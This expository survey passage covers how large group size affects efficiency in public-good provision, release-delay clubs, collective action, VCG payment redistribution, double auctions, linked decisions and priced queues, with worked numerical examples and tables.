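Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved this kind of failure for a yes-or-no decision that everyone must agree to and whose cost grows in proportion to the group. With independent valuations, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. According to Xi and Xie, the original proof shows the probability shrinking at least as fast as n^(−1/4), and the limit on revenue improves this bound to n^(−1/2).

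*Public-Good Provision with Many Participants* (Hellwig 2003) keeps the cost independent of the group's size and reaches the opposite conclusion. If there is a limit to how large a project is worth having, the best achievable provision approaches the efficient level as the group grows. Norman explains that the contribution needed from each person shrinks like 1/n, while the chance of being decisive shrinks only like 1/√n, so people are willing to pay more than is needed. If a larger project is always worth having, Hellwig finds that, for standard benefit and cost functions, provision keeps growing but falls ever further behind the efficient level.

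Xi and Xie locate the boundary between the two results at a cost that grows like √n. If the cost grows more slowly than that, the following rule works in large groups:

1. Add up the reported valuations.
2. Build if the sum is at least nμ + α, where μ is the average valuation in the distribution and α is a negative number that moves away from zero as the group grows.
3. Charge each person the lowest report at which the group would still have built, given everyone else's reports.

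Most people pay nothing, since the group would usually have built whatever they reported. Lowering the threshold makes building more likely but leaves fewer people decisive, so less money comes in. For 500 people with evenly spread valuations, the expected sum is 250 with a standard deviation of about 6.5, and the normal curve gives these approximate figures:

| Threshold for the sum | Chance of building | Average total payment | Largest cost covered on average |
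|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.50 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| 244 | 0.82 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 239 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 232 | 0.997 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

For a cost of 1, the threshold has to be about 238.2, and the group builds nearly 97% of the time. With 10,000 people and the same cost, the threshold can be about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the group builds 99.4% of the time. If the cost grows in proportion to √n, the chance of building never approaches 1. For example, at a cost of 0.166√n, the threshold has to be one standard deviation below the mean, and the group builds about 84% of the time at every size.

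This seems to make release delays unnecessary in the case Guo and colleagues study, where the cost is fixed. But the rule balances the budget only on average. In the 500-person example, about 95 groups in 100 build and nobody pays anything. A little over one group in 100 just reaches the threshold, and its members together pay around 70 times the cost. Somebody outside the group would have to lend the money and wait for such a surplus. Xi and Xie also consider sharing the surplus or shortfall equally among everyone, which balances every budget. People can then gain by lying, though the most that anyone can gain on average shrinks faster than 1/√n.

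The rule also fails more often than M(d), so for 500 people the expected longest wait is about 0.034, against 0.01 under M(0.01).

### Why the threshold rule needs the Berry–Esseen theorem

The central limit theorem applies to a threshold that stays a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. In this rule, the threshold moves outwards and the average payment shrinks as the group grows. A proof has to show that the payment still covers the cost after allowing for the error in the normal approximation, so it needs a bound on how fast that error shrinks.

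The Berry–Esseen theorem gives that rate for any single probability, and the average total payment is an integral of such probabilities. Xi and Xie apply the limit out to a distance of n^(3/4) from the mean and use Chebyshev's inequality beyond that, for a total error of at most a constant times n^(1/4). The payment is of order √n times the height of the normal curve at the threshold, and it stays well above n^(1/4) as long as α grows more slowly than √(n ln n). α must also grow faster than √n for the chance of building to approach 1, so the rule achieves both aims only in the narrow band between these two growth rates.

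The same theorem has an error of order 1/√n, which was too large to show that M(d) rarely fails, because the probability of failure shrinks exponentially. Here the error is small compared with the chance of not building, which shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of n.

Skipping this step leaves a gap that is easy to miss. In the published version of *Strength in numbers* (2023), Xi and Xie argue that Hellwig's 2003 proof has such a gap, although they accept its result. They say the proof shows that the budget balances when the adjustment to the threshold is fixed, and that the outcome becomes efficient as the adjustment goes to minus infinity, but not that the budget still balances while the adjustment is changing. Readers can test a proof about release delays in the same way. If d, k and the margin all change with n, the bound has to hold when they change together.

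The designer has to know the average of the valuations but not their density, and Xi and Xie point out that estimating an average takes far fewer observations than estimating a density. The rule works without the density because a person's valuation is positively correlated with her virtual value whatever the distribution, so the designer can use the sum of valuations as a stand-in for the revenue that the group could raise.

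All these results assume that people pay only for what their own payment changes. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) found that laboratory groups of up to 100 people provided a public good in the same way as small groups, even though the effect of one contribution was almost negligible. So a real group without exclusion may do better than the theorems suggest, but a designer can't calculate how likely that is from the distribution of valuations.

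### What exclusion changes

When the group can exclude people, someone who refuses to pay loses her own access even if she isn't decisive, however many others there are. That is why the money raised can grow like n instead of √n.

Norman's model has this feature and a cost proportional to the size of the group. He lets a mechanism admit a person with some probability between 0 and 1. In the release delay model, a person loses as much by waiting for 40% of the period as from a 40% chance of exclusion, so his results carry over. The dividing line for the cost per head is R*. Above it, the probability of building goes to zero under every mechanism with honest reporting, voluntary participation and a budget that balances on average. The proof uses the mechanism that builds as often as possible, regardless of welfare. This mechanism charges the price that raises the most money, and by Chebyshev's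 inequality the money per head settles at R*, which is less than the cost per head. The group could still build if it happened to contain unusually many people with high valuations, but the probability of that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

If the cost per head is below R*, the probability that the best mechanism builds goes to 1 as the group grows, and Norman's fixed fee does almost as well. The group sets the fee in advance, builds only if the fees cover the cost, and admits those who pay. The fee should be slightly above the lowest one that covers the cost, in case fewer people pay than expected. With evenly spread valuations and a cost of 0.1 per head, the lowest such fee is about 0.113, which about 88.7% of people will pay. A profit-maximising seller would charge 0.5 and shut out half the group. Norman finds that when the only choice is whether to build, such a seller makes that choice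 correctly but turns too many people away.

A designer who wants the shortest longest wait would instead choose a deadline near 0.4. The two choices differ a great deal:

| | Fee of 0.113 for the whole period | Deadline of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who wait | 11% | 50% |
| How long they wait | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average wait per person | 0.113 | 0.2 |
| Welfare lost per person | 0.006 | 0.05 |

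If everyone had the project at once, the group's surplus would be 0.4 per person. The fee loses under 2% of that, and the deadline loses 12.5%. This conflict between the longest wait and the total wait fades as the group grows if the cost is fixed, but not if the cost is proportional to the group's size. With a proportional cost, the total wait also grows without limit, because the floor r* becomes r* × C(n).

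Norman points out that once the money is in, a planner who cares about everyone wants to open access to all, and people who foresee this have no reason to pay. A release delay has the same problem, and a longer delay makes early release more tempting. A club gains little by releasing a bug early when the wait is 0.008 of the bug's useful life, but a lot when the wait is 0.4. Norman argues that a planner can often plausibly commit to restricting access, for instance when people pay as they use the project, as on a toll road, and the operator has debts to cover.

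### When the group needs participants instead of money

When a project needs people's effort, the number of participants required takes the place of the cost. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, study a group that succeeds once m of its n members have joined an action, and everyone then gets the same benefit. Joining has a private cost that differs from person to person and for some exceeds the benefit. In each period, those who haven't joined can join irrevocably or wait to see what others do.

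If one participant is enough, the group eventually succeeds whenever somebody's cost is below the benefit, and the only loss is delay. If it needs more than one but not everyone, it may succeed or fail permanently, because each period without enough volunteers makes those who remain more pessimistic about the others' costs, until nobody else will join.

In large groups this uncertainty disappears. Success comes either almost at once or not at all, depending on how the required share of the group, m/n, changes as n grows. The boundary is the cube root of 1/n, which corresponds to n^(2/3) participants, or about 100 people in a group of 1,000 and 10,000 in a group of a million. (These figures show the rate of growth only, because the result leaves constants open.) Battaglini and Palfrey give an intuition for costs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

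1. For immediate success, about m people must join in the first period, so everyone with a cost up to about m/n has to be willing.
2. A person with a cost of m/n joins only if her chance of being decisive is at least of that order.
3. When about m people are expected to join, that chance is at most of order 1/√m.
4. So m/n can be at most of order 1/√m, which means that m can be at most of order n^(2/3).

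If the required number grows faster than this, everyone's expected gain goes to zero in every equilibrium. This happens even if the requirement is only one person in a thousand. To prove it, Battaglini and Palfrey show that a coordinator who collects reports and tells people whether to join could reproduce any outcome of the game. Their companion paper, *Organizing for Collective Action* (2024), shows that when the number grows this fast, even the best such coordinator fails in the limit. If the number grows more slowly, immediate success is one possible equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't show that the group will reach it.

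Waiting plays a different role here than in M(d). All members get the benefit at the same moment, so a participant can't use effort to get access before the others. Her only return on effort is the chance that it changes the outcome.

### Which sequence to use for a real group

Norman defends a cost proportional to group size as a normalisation, though a real bridge doesn't cost more to build because more people move to town. His theorems show that any group above a certain size behaves almost like the limit, so the limit is useful if it preserves what makes the real problem hard. With a fixed cost, the contribution needed per head falls towards zero as the group grows, and a tiny tax on everyone would pay for the project. A proportional cost keeps the contribution per head significant.

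For a group whose size and cost are known, the bound with (1 + s) × C(n)/(nR*) gives a guarantee whichever sequence we choose. The choice matters for deciding which limit theorem describes the group, and the size of C(n)/(nR*) is a good guide. For 500 people with evenly spread valuations and a cost of 1, this ratio is 0.008, and the fixed-cost limit describes the group well. With a cost of 50 it is 0.4, and Norman's limit is the better description. The longest wait still vanishes as the group grows with the cost fixed at 50, but the required deadline falls to 0.01 only when the group reaches 20,000 people.

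The cost of a single bug or a serial novel probably stays the same as the group grows. A club that buys more bugs as it grows can treat each one as a separate project, and the deadline for each still shrinks like 1/n. But a seller who knows the size of the club may raise the price. The club can pay up to nearly nR*, and at that price the deadline is close to 1. Guo and colleagues' model takes the price as given.

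New members can also change R*. Suppose a club of 500 with evenly spread valuations adds 500 people who don't value the project at all. The share of people willing to pay any given price halves, so R* falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The group has doubled, but nR* stays at 125 and the deadline stays at 0.008. A buyers' club that attracts members with free information should expect R* to fall somewhat as it grows, and should check that nR* is rising faster than the cost before it promises shorter waits.

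## Using the same argument for other mechanisms

The upper bounds for M(d) on the longest wait and the total wait both follow from the same four steps, none of which depends on delay:

1. Find an event on which the loss is small, say at most ℓ.
2. Use a tail bound to show that this event fails to happen with probability at most P.
3. Work out the largest loss W that a failure can cause.
4. Conclude that the expected loss is at most ℓ + P × W.

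For the longest wait, the event is that at least k + 1 people will pay, ℓ is the deadline d, and W is 1. For the total wait, ℓ is (1 + ε)r* and W is n. P × W has to go to zero, so the faster W grows, the stronger the tail bound must be. Norman's result on fixed fees fits the same outline, and so does the limit result for auctions that calculate each bidder's price from the other bids.

If the mechanism isn't strategy-proof, a proof also has to bound how far people misreport before it can apply step 2.

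### Returning the payments that keep people honest

*An Asymptotically Optimal VCG Redistribution Mechanism for the Public Project Problem* (Guo, 2019) applies these steps to a project that everybody may use, such as a bridge. The project costs 1, valuations lie between 0 and 1, and the group builds exactly when the valuations add up to at least 1. Each person contributes 1/n if the group builds and saves 1/n if it doesn't. The model doesn't require participation to be voluntary, so even someone who values the bridge at 0 contributes when it is built, and the √n limit on what a group can raise without exclusion doesn't apply.

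The starting point is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which Hellwig also examines. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the loss this causes the others. Suppose three people have valuations 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The sum is 1.1, so the group builds. The other two would have preferred not to build, because their shares of the cost total 0.667 and the bridge is worth only 0.4 to them. The first person's report therefore costs them 0.267, which she pays on top of her share. The other two don't change the decision, so they pay nothing extra.

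The 0.267 is wasted unless the group can return it to its members, but a refund that depends on a person's own report would give that person a reason to misreport. *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022) credits Cavallo with the idea of running VCG first and then returning as much as possible without affecting incentives or creating a deficit. Cavallo's rule gives each person 1/n of the smallest total VCG payment possible given the other people's reports.

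In an auction of one item, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, Cavallo's rule works for any set of bids. The two highest bidders each receive 1/n of the third-highest bid, and everyone else receives 1/n of the second-highest. The money left over is 2/n times the difference between the second- and third-highest bids. With ten bidders and top bids of 10, 9 and 6, the winner pays 9 and 0.6 is left over. The leftover shrinks like 1/n without any assumption about the distribution of bids, so the proof doesn't need a tail bound.

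For a bridge, the rule can refund nothing. If one person values it at 1 and everyone else at 0, VCG charges her (n − 1)/n. But any of the others could have reported 1, and then nobody would have had to pay. The smallest payment consistent with the other reports is therefore 0, and so is every refund. The group keeps only 1/n of the possible welfare of 1.

### With random valuations, 20 people are plenty

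Payments arise only when one person's report could change the decision, which can't happen if the other valuations already add up to 1. Guo's mechanism picks three people at random and bases each one's refund on the valuations of the other two and the sum of the remaining n − 3. It then averages over all possible triples, so the final payments aren't random. If the remaining n − 3 valuations add up to at least 1, the group will build regardless of what the three report, and the refunds are exactly right. Three people can contribute at most 3 to the total, so nothing is lost once all the valuations sum to at least 4.

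Here the event is that the sum reaches 4, and ℓ is 0. With evenly spread valuations the sum has mean n/2 and variance n/12, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(sum below 4) ≤ n/(3(n − 8)²).

Guo concludes that nothing is lost with probability at least 0.954 for 20 people and 0.991 for 50. Because each valuation lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality also applies, and it bounds the probability of a loss by e^(−2(n/2 − 4)²/n). The exact probability comes from the known formula for a sum of independent uniform variables.

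| People | Chebyshev | Hoeffding | Exact chance that the sum is below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.046 | 0.027 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50 | 0.0094 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻³⁵ |

For 20 people, Hoeffding's bound raises Guo's 0.954 only to 0.973, but for 50 it lowers the failure probability from about one in a hundred to about one in 46 million.

W. Guo's older mechanism, which guarantees (n + 1)/(2n) of the best possible welfare, also loses nothing once the sum reaches 4. With 20 people, the sum is below 4 with probability at most 0.027, and the mechanism then loses at most 0.475 of the best possible welfare. The expected share lost is therefore at most 0.027 × 0.475, or about 0.013.

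But plain VCG, with no refunds, does even better on this test. Nobody pays anything if the valuations sum to at least 2, because each valuation is at most 1 and so everyone else's still sum to at least 1. For ten people with evenly spread valuations, the sum falls below 2 in about one group in 3,600. A theorem about independent valuations therefore gives no reason to add refunds. Refunds matter for sets of valuations that random draws almost never produce, such as a single person who values the bridge at 1.

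### The worst case needs 100,000 people

Guo's main theorem in 2019 covers every possible set of valuations, on the assumption that each is a fraction with a denominator of at most C. The proof follows the four steps again, but the randomness comes from the choice of three people and not from the valuations:

1. The refunds are exact for any triple in which at least two people report 0.
2. If the valuations sum to less than 4, at most 4C people can have a positive valuation, because each of these is at least 1/C. A random triple contains two or more of them with probability at most about 3 × (4C/n)².
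3. A bad triple can cost up to n − 1 times the best possible welfare.
4. The share of welfare lost is therefore at most about 48C²/n.

W grows with n here, as it does for the total wait, so a failure probability of order 1/n² leaves a loss of order 1/n. For C = 10, Guo reports a guarantee of 0.553 for 10,000 people, 0.953 for 100,000 and 0.995 for a million.

In the same paper, the probability that nothing is lost reaches 0.954 with 20 people if valuations are independent and evenly spread, but the share of welfare that the group keeps in the worst case reaches 0.953 only with 100,000 people. A reader who sees only "asymptotically optimal" can't tell which of these two kinds of result a paper has proved.

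The assumption about denominators is also more demanding than it looks. Guo calls it not too restrictive because amounts of money satisfy it, but the model scales the cost to 1. If people value a $10,000 bridge in whole dollars, C is therefore 10,000, and by the same count a guarantee of about 0.95 would need about 100 billion people.

In the 2026 paper, Guo shows that without the assumption, the 2019 mechanism can collect and keep almost three times the best possible welfare. This happens when everyone values the project at exactly 1/n. The newer mechanism handles that case easily. To calculate a person's payment, it must estimate how far the total falls short of 1 without using her own report. It replaces her report with one drawn from the other people's and averages over all the draws. If everyone reports 1/n, every draw equals her report and the estimate is exact.

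In other cases the estimate has an error, but the error is a known function of the unknown total, so the mechanism can estimate it too. After m rounds the remaining error is at most 1/Hₘ of the average report, with Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m as before. A small surcharge, also independent of the person's own report, then prevents a deficit.

The 1/Hₘ bound is easier to prove if the draws come from all n reports, including the person's own, which the mechanism can't allow. Guo proves the bound for this forbidden version and then limits how much the result can change in the permitted one. Each draw picks the person's own report with probability only 1/n, so the two versions almost always agree. But the number of draws grows like m2ᵐ, which limits how many rounds a group of a given size can use. According to Guo, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof that people couldn't read,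 and Guo rewrote the proof over more than twenty passes.

### Double auctions work well with a handful of traders

In a double auction, m sellers each have one item and m buyers each want one. Everyone submits a price, and all trades take place at a single price that balances supply and demand. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, study a version in which the price is the (m + 1)th lowest of the 2m submitted prices. A seller can't affect the price at which she sells, so she submits her true value. A buyer's own bid may set the price, so she bids less than the item is worth to her, and some worthwhile trades don't happen.

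The auction isn't strategy-proof, so the proof has to bound how much buyers shade their bids. When a buyer raises her bid slightly, she may overtake the trader who sets the price and win an item. Or her own bid may be the one that sets the price, in which case she only pays more. The first possibility becomes more important as the market grows, because more rivals have prices just above hers. If the other traders are honest and all values come from one distribution F with density f, her best bid b satisfies

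v − b = F(b)/(m × f(b)).

For evenly spread values, b is v × m/(m + 1), and it is also an equilibrium for all the buyers to shade their bids this way. A buyer who values the item at 0.6 bids 0.40 with two traders on each side and 0.55 with twelve.

Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, prove that misreporting shrinks like 1/m and the share of the gains lost shrinks like 1/m². Shading by about 1/m blocks a trade only if the buyer's and seller's values are within about 1/m of each other, so each lost trade was worth only about 1/m. The average number of lost trades stays roughly constant while the total gains grow in proportion to m, so the share lost is about 1/m².

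In 1989, Satterthwaite and Williams calculated the losses for evenly spread values. The table compares the auction with the best mechanism that private information allows and with a fixed price of 0.5. At the fixed price, a lottery decides who trades if the numbers of people who want to buy and sell differ.

| Traders on each side | Double auction | Best possible mechanism | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
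| 2 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.75% | 0.69% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 0.42% | 0.39% | 14.6% |
| 12 | 0.18% | 0.17% | 12.6% |

With m traders on each side, the auction's loss shrinks at close to the 1/m² rate even in these tiny markets. The loss multiplied by m² is 0.30 for two traders on each side, 0.28 for four and 0.26 for twelve. The fixed price is strategy-proof, and its loss also goes to zero, but only like 1/√m, because the numbers of willing buyers and willing sellers typically differ by something on the order of √m, and the extra people can't trade.

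We couldn't have learned this from the theorem alone. For evenly spread values, the general bound in the 1989 paper allows a buyer to shade by up to v(2 − v)/((1 − v)m). If v is 0.9 and there are eight traders on each side, the bound is 1.24, more than the item could be worth to anyone, while the equilibrium shading is 0.1. The evidence about small markets comes from solving for the equilibrium, just as the evidence about M(d) for the total wait came from simulation.

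In their 2002 paper, Satterthwaite and Williams prove that no mechanism's worst-case loss over a range of distributions shrinks at a faster rate than the double auction's. They note that another mechanism could still do better in small markets or for particular distributions. To check this, they compared the double auction with the best possible mechanism for two, four and eight traders on each side and a variety of distributions. The auction's loss was at most marginally larger, though the comparison covers only the distributions they tried.

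Shared shocks do less damage here than to a fixed deadline, because the price adjusts to the reports. In *Price Discovery*, Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2018) model each trader's value as the sum of a common component, about which nobody knows anything in advance, and a private one. The part of a buyer's shading that comes from her influence on the price shrinks like 1/η, where η is the factor by which the market has grown. In one computed example, where the private component has a standard deviation of 1, it falls from 0.72 with four buyers and two sellers to 0.08 with 32 buyers and 16 sellers.

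The price itself converges more slowly. Its error as an estimate of the price in an infinitely large market shrinks only like 1/√η, because a finite set of traders is an imperfect sample of the population. This result assumes that the bids converge like 1/η, which the three authors support by calculation but don't prove. They also found a small market that the limit describes badly. With three buyers, two sellers and private components clustered around two separate points, there is no equilibrium in which all buyers use the same rule, but there is one after adding one buyer and one seller.

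### Many decisions for one small group

A group that can't grow may still be able to use the law of large numbers if it makes the same kind of decision many times. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) keeps the number of people fixed and lets the number of decisions, K, go to infinity.

Suppose two people choose between options a and b, and each person's preference for b over a is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. They want to choose the option that gives the larger total. If they ask each other for these numbers, both claim to care strongly, so the best they can do is vote and toss a coin when they disagree. That picks the worse option one time in eight.

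A mechanism can link K such decisions by requiring each person to report each of the four numbers exactly K/4 times. Exaggerating on one decision then means understating on another, and a person would rather win where she cares more. She may still have to lie, because her real preferences won't split into exact quarters. The share of decisions on which she has to lie is of order 1/√K. In this example it is about 0.69/√K, or 7% for 100 decisions and 0.7% for 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the distance from full efficiency shrinks at that rate or faster.

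Their mechanism needs no payments, and coalitions gain almost nothing by lying together when K is large. Someone who is as truthful as the quota allows gets close to her target utility whatever the others do. However, the designer must know how often each preference occurs, and the preferences must be independent across decisions as well as people.

The argument also has to account for people who would rather not take part. If a seller in 500 linked bargains values every item at 0.7 or more, the quota forces her to sell some at a loss. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let people see the outcomes and then withdraw from the whole package. The probability that anyone wants to withdraw goes to zero as K grows. If people could withdraw from individual decisions instead, they would have an incentive to lie and then withdraw wherever the lie had hurt them.

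A buyers' club that buys many bugs could, in principle, use such quotas to limit how often a member claims to have no interest. It might then need hardly any delay, even with few members. But members would have to commit to a long series of purchases. If the purchases are spread over time, members who discount the future heavily care about only the next few, so the effective K may be small.

### Delay as a product feature

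Firms also sell shorter waits, for example in parcel delivery and passport renewal. *Optimal Price and Delay Differentiation in Large-Scale Queueing Systems*, by Maglaras, Yao and Zeevi, analyses a firm that maximises revenue from two types of customer, one more impatient than the other. A customer who values the service at V, pays p and waits d gets V − p − c × d, where c is her cost per unit of waiting. The cost of waiting here does not depend on V, whereas in the model with release delays, waiting costs more to people who value the project more.

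Calculating queues exactly is difficult because prices and waits both affect demand, and demand in turn affects the waits. The three authors replace the random arrivals with a steady flow and let the firm choose the delays freely, subject to its capacity. This fluid approximation drops some of the real constraints, so its revenue is an upper limit on what any real system can earn. The lower bound on the total wait relaxed a constraint for the same purpose, by requiring the budget to balance only on average.

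In the simplified problem, impatient customers don't wait at all, and the others wait just long enough to keep impatient customers from switching to the cheaper service. If express service costs $60, standard service costs $20 and waiting costs an impatient customer $10 a day, the standard wait must be four days. The firm then charges these prices in the real system and gives express customers priority. If the queue alone doesn't make standard customers wait long enough, the firm also holds their orders back.

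Above a certain size, this real system's revenue stays within a fixed amount of the upper limit, however large the system becomes. Approximations of this type usually leave a gap that grows like √n, where n is the number of servers, because they ignore random fluctuations of that size. The gap stays bounded here because standard customers always have to queue when capacity is tight, and the length of that queue settles at a predictable level.

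With two service classes and all servers busy, the delay the firm adds deliberately goes to zero as the system grows, because congestion alone makes standard customers wait long enough. If some servers stay idle, the firm has to add the delay itself, and that delay doesn't shrink. With three or more classes, deliberate delay remains whatever the capacity.

Information is like a service with unlimited spare capacity, so all of the delay in M(d) has to be deliberate. That delay still vanishes in large groups because the club needs only a fixed sum. But a seller who wanted as much money as possible would never give the information to people who refuse to pay.
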